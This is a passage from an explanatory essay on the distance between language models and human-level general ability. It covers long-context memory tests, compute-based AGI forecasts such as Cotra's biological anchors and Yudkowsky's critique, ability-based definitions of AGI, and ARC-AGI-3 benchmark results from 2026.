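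Retrieval keeps the full record instead. The program turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, does the same with the question, and gives the model the passages with the most similar lists. This fails if the relevant passage doesn't resemble the question. Finally, developers can train the weights on new material, but this brings back the problem of overwriting and is impractical to do separately for every user and conversation.

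These methods broke down in NoLiMa, a 2025 set of tests that hid one fact in a long text and asked about it in different words. For example, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, then one of the stronger models, was right 99.3% of the time with short texts but 69.7% with 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models fell below half their short-text scores. Programs have been able to find exact words in files of that length for decades, so the difficulty was recognising the fact when the question used different words, and picking it out from the surrounding text.

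LongMemEval tests memory of long chat histories with a user. Commercial assistants and models given the long histories were about 30% less accurate than when they saw only the relevant material. MemoryAgentBench included facts that later statements replaced, and every system scored below 10% on questions that required combining several such facts. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and scores have probably risen since. Some measures of general ability now score long-term memory separately.

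### Power or design

Storage is clearly not the obstacle. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes. Keeping them in view is far more expensive, because the network stores its own working numbers for each token. In a network laid out like Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers that each keep 2,048 numbers of two bytes, the total for a million tokens would be:

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 330 gigabytes

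That is about 80,000 times the size of the text, and nearly twice what a B200 chip can hold, for one conversation. More hardware does let a model use more text at once, but the model's design makes this take a lot of memory.

With enough computing power, a network can also learn new material without losing the old, by retraining from scratch on both. Retraining EfficientNet-B0 with a new category added to its training pictures would take one B200 about 11 minutes at peak speed. Retraining a language model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take a data centre with 100,000 of these chips about six days. Replaying a small sample of the old material is often enough and takes much less computation. Google researchers also found in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forget less when they learn new tasks.

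Still, design looks like the larger part of the problem. A faster chip would train the fruit network on chillies in less time, but the network would still forget apples. A nutcracker, whose brain weighs a few grams, remembers where it buried a seed after doing so once, and nothing suggests that it has to replay all its past experience to store the new memory. Current systems can store an event exactly, or learn gradually from thousands of examples, but they have no equally good way to learn something lasting from a single event. Patel's complaint that language models cannot learn on the job is about this gap, and so is the 2026 work on learning from a child's head-camera video as it arrives.

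## Estimating the distance to human-level general ability

It is hard to judge how far language models are from human-level general ability because their abilities are uneven. A model that can prove a theorem, which most people can't do, may be unable to remember last week's conversation, which nearly everyone can. Some researchers compare the computing power of brains and machines to estimate when machines will have enough. Others test machines on a list of human abilities to find which are missing.

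### Reading a date off a price curve

The simplest forecast starts with a brain-compute estimate, extends the trend in computer prices, and finds the year when a machine of that power becomes affordable. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, by about 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would manage this in 2023. Both forecasts appear in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a hostile history of such estimates by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with human-level general ability.)

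Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, but nothing like human intelligence followed. A graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2023 could do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 1/200 of what Kurzweil expected for that price.

Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, turned several brain-compute estimates into prices. Renting one FLOP/s for an hour cost about $10⁻¹³ in 2015, so Moravec's later figure for the brain, which she converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, came to:

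3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s × $10⁻¹³ = $3 an hour

She assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years and asked when each machine would cost as little as a person paid $100 an hour. The last three estimates come from Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered copying the brain at different levels of detail.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
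|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Copying each neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Copying the cells' electrical activity | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Copying the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The dates span almost half a century, so they are a poor guide for planning. But Grace pointed out that researchers would still learn something as the dates passed. If machines clearly had a brain's computing power and still lacked human-level ability, hardware could not be overwhelmingly important. By Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, machines have now reached that point, though their method left out the computation needed for training.

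### From running compute to training compute

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include that cost in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level general ability, but people have mostly read the report as a forecast of both.

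Cotra started with Carlsmith's work on the brain and took 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as her central estimate for running a transformative system. She then estimated how many adjustable parameters a neural network of that size would have, and how many examples it would need to set them. The last ingredient was the length of each example. A network can learn to predict the next word from a fraction of a second of processing, but it might have to run a business for months to find out whether its plan worked. The calculation is:

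training compute = running compute × time per example × number of examples

With 10¹⁴ examples, a round number chosen here for illustration, a system that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need:

| Time per example | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1 hour | about 4 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 1 year | about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP |

The time per example alone changes the estimate by a factor of 30 million. Cotra therefore calculated several versions and added other "anchors", biological quantities that might indicate how much training compute is required. One was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, which is only 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years). Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which exceeds 10⁴⁰ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90% of her probability among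 the anchors and assigned 10% to the possibility that all of them were far too low.

To get a date, she forecast how much training compute developers could afford. Three trends mattered: the price of computation, the amount that developers would spend, and the algorithmic progress that lets them do more with each FLOP. Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had needed about 10²³ FLOP. If a transformative system needs 10³⁵ FLOP and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in:

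log₁₀(10³⁵ ÷ 10²³) ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

That would be 2042. Cotra's median was later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it was 2052. Her model gave transformative AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2031, and put the probability that it would arrive this century at nearly 80%. When Cotra released the draft, she had warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

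### One input, fifteen years

Shor's study of honeybees shows how much the forecast date for transformative AI depends on the assumed computing requirement. Cotra had assumed that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same job. Shor estimated that bees used 1,000 times as much computation as a neural network to sort pictures, and so tried dividing the human figure by 1,000. This gave a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running a transformative system. Using that range in Cotra's model, with everything else unchanged, moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035.

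Shor advised readers to move their median only to 2045, because the comparison had so many weaknesses. Dividing by 20 instead, as Rohin Shah suggested, also gives about 2045. If a fairer count removes the network's advantage, the median should stay at 2050. The comparison with insects in a maze can therefore support three dates, depending on how one counts the operations of a small neural network.

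Shor took the result as mild support for Cotra's approach, because a factor of 1,000 is not much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimates. The result shows that brains and networks are not wildly different in this one task. But an input that nobody can measure to within a factor of 1,000 is a weak basis for choosing between 2035 and 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks better measurements would not help. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, much of which is an invented conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes from this that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they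 know less about it.

In his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Moravec and Cotra had worked hard to measure it, but they could not derive a date from it without the other two.

He also thought estimates based on the brain were more likely to be too high than too low. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another, which for some problems takes far less computation in total. This agrees with McCarthy's view that the brain shows how much computing power is enough, not the minimum needed. It also suggests that researchers, who are always looking for methods that need less computation,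 will find them.

Cotra's model accounted for better methods by assuming that the required computation halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this rate had held in the past, the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computation. He thought this was absurd, and the limits of early ImageNet designs support his view.

Defenders of the report replied that its estimate works better as a latest date than as a prediction. If the methods of 2020 would be affordable by about 2050, then finding a better method could only make the date earlier. This is a good answer to the objection that Cotra had to know how people would build the system. But a latest date is much less useful than a median, because it doesn't show how much earlier the system might arrive. It also holds only if the methods of 2020 would work with enough computation.

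The 20-watt analogy also has a weakness, which is that ability closely follows training compute among AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found this across a variety of tests. Compute is therefore a useful measure of progress from one AI system to the next, whether or not anyone can express the brain's computation in FLOP/s.

### Which inputs proved wrong

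By 2025, researchers could compare Cotra's assumptions with five years of data. John Crox did so in a report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten, applies Crox's findings to Cotra's original model.

Cotra had been close on the price of computation and on how much companies would spend, which was impressive in 2020, before most of the giant data centres. She had left out the growing length of training runs. Her big mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Crox's figure, based on Epoch AI's data, was 200%. Altogether, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In the example with a gap of 10¹², the higher rate gives:

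12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

That moves the date from 2042 to 2032. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based the 30% mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implies a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a well-defined test. But efficiency improves faster on hard targets than on easy ones like AlexNet's score. Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate for ImageNet, about 150% a year, would have brought her much closer if it had existed in 2020.

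She wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticized this, arguing that a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers its author had hardly studied. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

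The article's assessment of Yudkowsky is mixed. No completely new kind of AI had replaced large neural networks by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive well before 2050, either because current methods worked sooner or because people found better ones, and this now looks right.

These checks concern how fast effective compute has grown. They can't show how much a human-level system needs, because nobody can measure that until one exists. The article finds Cotra's anchors plausible partly because they fit a subjective judgement of how far AI has come and how far it has left to go. The 2030 date therefore depends on both good measurements of growth and a guess at how much compute is needed.

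### Ten abilities and one score

Counting abilities avoids having to estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, including several well-known critics of current AI, defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in range and skill. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and these into narrower ones that existing tests can measure.

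The researchers chose ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total score. A system that can do everything a well-educated adult can do would score 100%. They left out physical skills such as movement and touch.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
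| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's four points for vision came from recognising and describing pictures (2 out of 4) and generating them (2 out of 3). It scored zero for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating and folding shapes, and for scanning a picture, as in solving a maze. Both models also scored zero for storing new memories, such as a person's name from yesterday or the plot of a film watched last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and think developers hide it with long context windows.

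The total depends heavily on the weights. Visual reasoning and scanning together are worth only 3 of the 100 points, so a model could fail every maze and shape puzzle and still score 97%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also accept that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

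How the scores are combined matters even more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that a very weak ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and varies how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. One well-known way to penalise weakness is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5 it gives 0%, because one of the ten is zero. If GPT-5 earned a single point out of 10 for long-term memory, the result would be:

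(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.49, or 49%

The same point would raise the ordinary total from 57% to 58%. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement takes a machine halfway to human-level ability, or that a machine with GPT-5's skills has covered none of the distance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that fixing the psychological theory does not fix how it is applied to machines. Evaluators still choose the tests, the weights, the memory conditions and the method of combining scores, and these choices can determine the conclusion.

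In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of late 2026 have no official total. Some of GPT-5's scores are certainly too low for these newer models. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but Qwen3.8-Max scored 82% on BabyVision.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that closing most of the remaining distance will take only ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. His forecast can be checked if someone keeps giving the tests.

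### A sample of adults as the yardstick

The well-educated adult who has mastered all ten abilities is imaginary. Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses real people as the standard instead. It has its own list of ten abilities: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The last two combine several of the others.

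One proposal is to give each system a wide range of tests that it can't have seen in training. A large sample of adults would take the same tests under the same conditions. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it should have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each ability, researchers would report the percentage of adults the system outscores. If it outscores 620 out of 1,000 adults on memory, for example, they would report 62%.

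This is a clearer standard than a total, but it's stricter than it looks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median on all ten abilities as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each ability separately, but few people are above the median on everything. If the ten scores were unrelated, the share would be:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, though still much less than half. Most adults would therefore have a "significant" weakness by this standard. A machine that falls slightly below the median on perception may be no more lopsided than an ordinary person.

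Burnell and colleagues propose testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. That would settle part of the argument about BabyVision, where a code interpreter raised some models' scores by about 50 points, although adults who can't program would gain little from one. The rule doesn't make sense for some tests, such as tests of memory, because a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown only that it can search.

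The framework came without results, and its three example profiles describe imaginary systems, because good private tests did not exist for many of the abilities. In a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, attention, social cognition, executive functions and awareness of one's own thinking. Researchers will have to run such tests on both people and machines before they can use the framework to measure the distance it describes.

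### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

One private test with a human comparison existed by then, though it covered a narrower set of skills. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle is a small turn-based game that the player has never seen. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The games need no language or outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

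The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system loses points if it needs many more actions than the median, so a score of 50% doesn't mean it solved half the levels.

Models' failures in the spring seemed to come more from poor understanding than from poor perception. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 correctly saw that objects moved as mirror images and passed the first level. On the second level, it found the new rule, a movable mirror line, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

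In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, the official test setup threw away the model's reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game instead of cutting them off. With these changes, the same model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup.

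ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both for a model released in September, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
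| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra performed almost equally well regardless of how much it reasoned, so most of its trouble in the standard setup came from losing its place between moves. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer.

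By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. But not every developer closed the gap. ARC Prize's results table lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the previous version of the test but only 2.55% on this one.

Which setup is fairer depends on the question. The adapted setup is closer to the human test, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a move ago without writing it down. The standard setup gives every model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and always have a definite goal, unlike most of life.

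A single weakness can be a misleading measure of how far machines are from human-level general ability. In March the gap between people and machines on this test was almost as large as it could be, but it lasted only months.

### A missing foundation or a local gap

By definition, a system that sees worse than a child does not have human-level general ability. Burnell and colleagues list ten abilities and say the same about a system that lags behind people in any of them. It is much less clear whether weak vision is also evidence about the system's other abilities.

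The argument that machines lack a foundation for general ability starts from human thought. Moravec thought that abstract thinking relies on much older machinery for seeing and moving, and Narayanan doubts that a machine can learn to reason as a separate skill. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts. On this view, a model that counts four legs on a five-legged cat has reported what it usually reads about cats instead of what the picture shows, and it might make the same mistake with an unusual contract or patient. High scores in mathematics could hide this fault, because mathematicians have already turned their problems into symbols and a model can practise on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check.

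This argument relies on evidence about people that may not apply to machines. Psychologists identified broad abilities by studying how scores vary together across people, all of whom had human brains and had grown up with human bodies. As Geoffrey Hinton put it in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, "We're building alien beings." In a machine, abilities in vision and mathematics may be largely unrelated.

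The mathematical results suggest that skill at mathematics and skill at unfamiliar puzzle games don't have much to do with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose a set of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. People usually draw such networks, but a model can work with them as lists of links. The same model scored 7.8% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July commentary, emphasized the contrast between such low scores and refuting an Erdős conjecture. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and had almost perfect results on the puzzle games too.

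Models did original mathematics despite weak vision, and their weakness on ARC-AGI-3 mostly disappeared without a new theory of intelligence. Both facts support Khoja and Hiscott's view that many of the remaining gaps are local, meaning developers can fix them one at a time.

Blind mathematicians show that people can do mathematics without sight, but not that they can do it without spatial reasoning, an area where GPT-5 scored zero. Leonhard Euler produced a large share of his work after losing nearly all his sight, and Bernard Morin, blind from childhood, helped show how to turn a sphere inside out without tearing it. Both had a strong sense of space, which Morin had built up largely through touch.

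To test the two views, developers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in their visual practice, since new models usually improve in many ways at once. If vision is a foundation for other abilities, the copy that learns to reason better about pictures should also do better at tasks without pictures, such as planning a route from a written description. If the gap is limited to vision, its other scores should hardly differ.

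The evidence so far suggests that the gap in mathematics is local, but it is weaker for work that depends on noticing what is actually there, such as repairing a machine or caring for a patient. A model's ability to prove theorems is poor evidence that it could do such work, just as its mistakes with mazes were poor evidence that it couldn't prove theorems.
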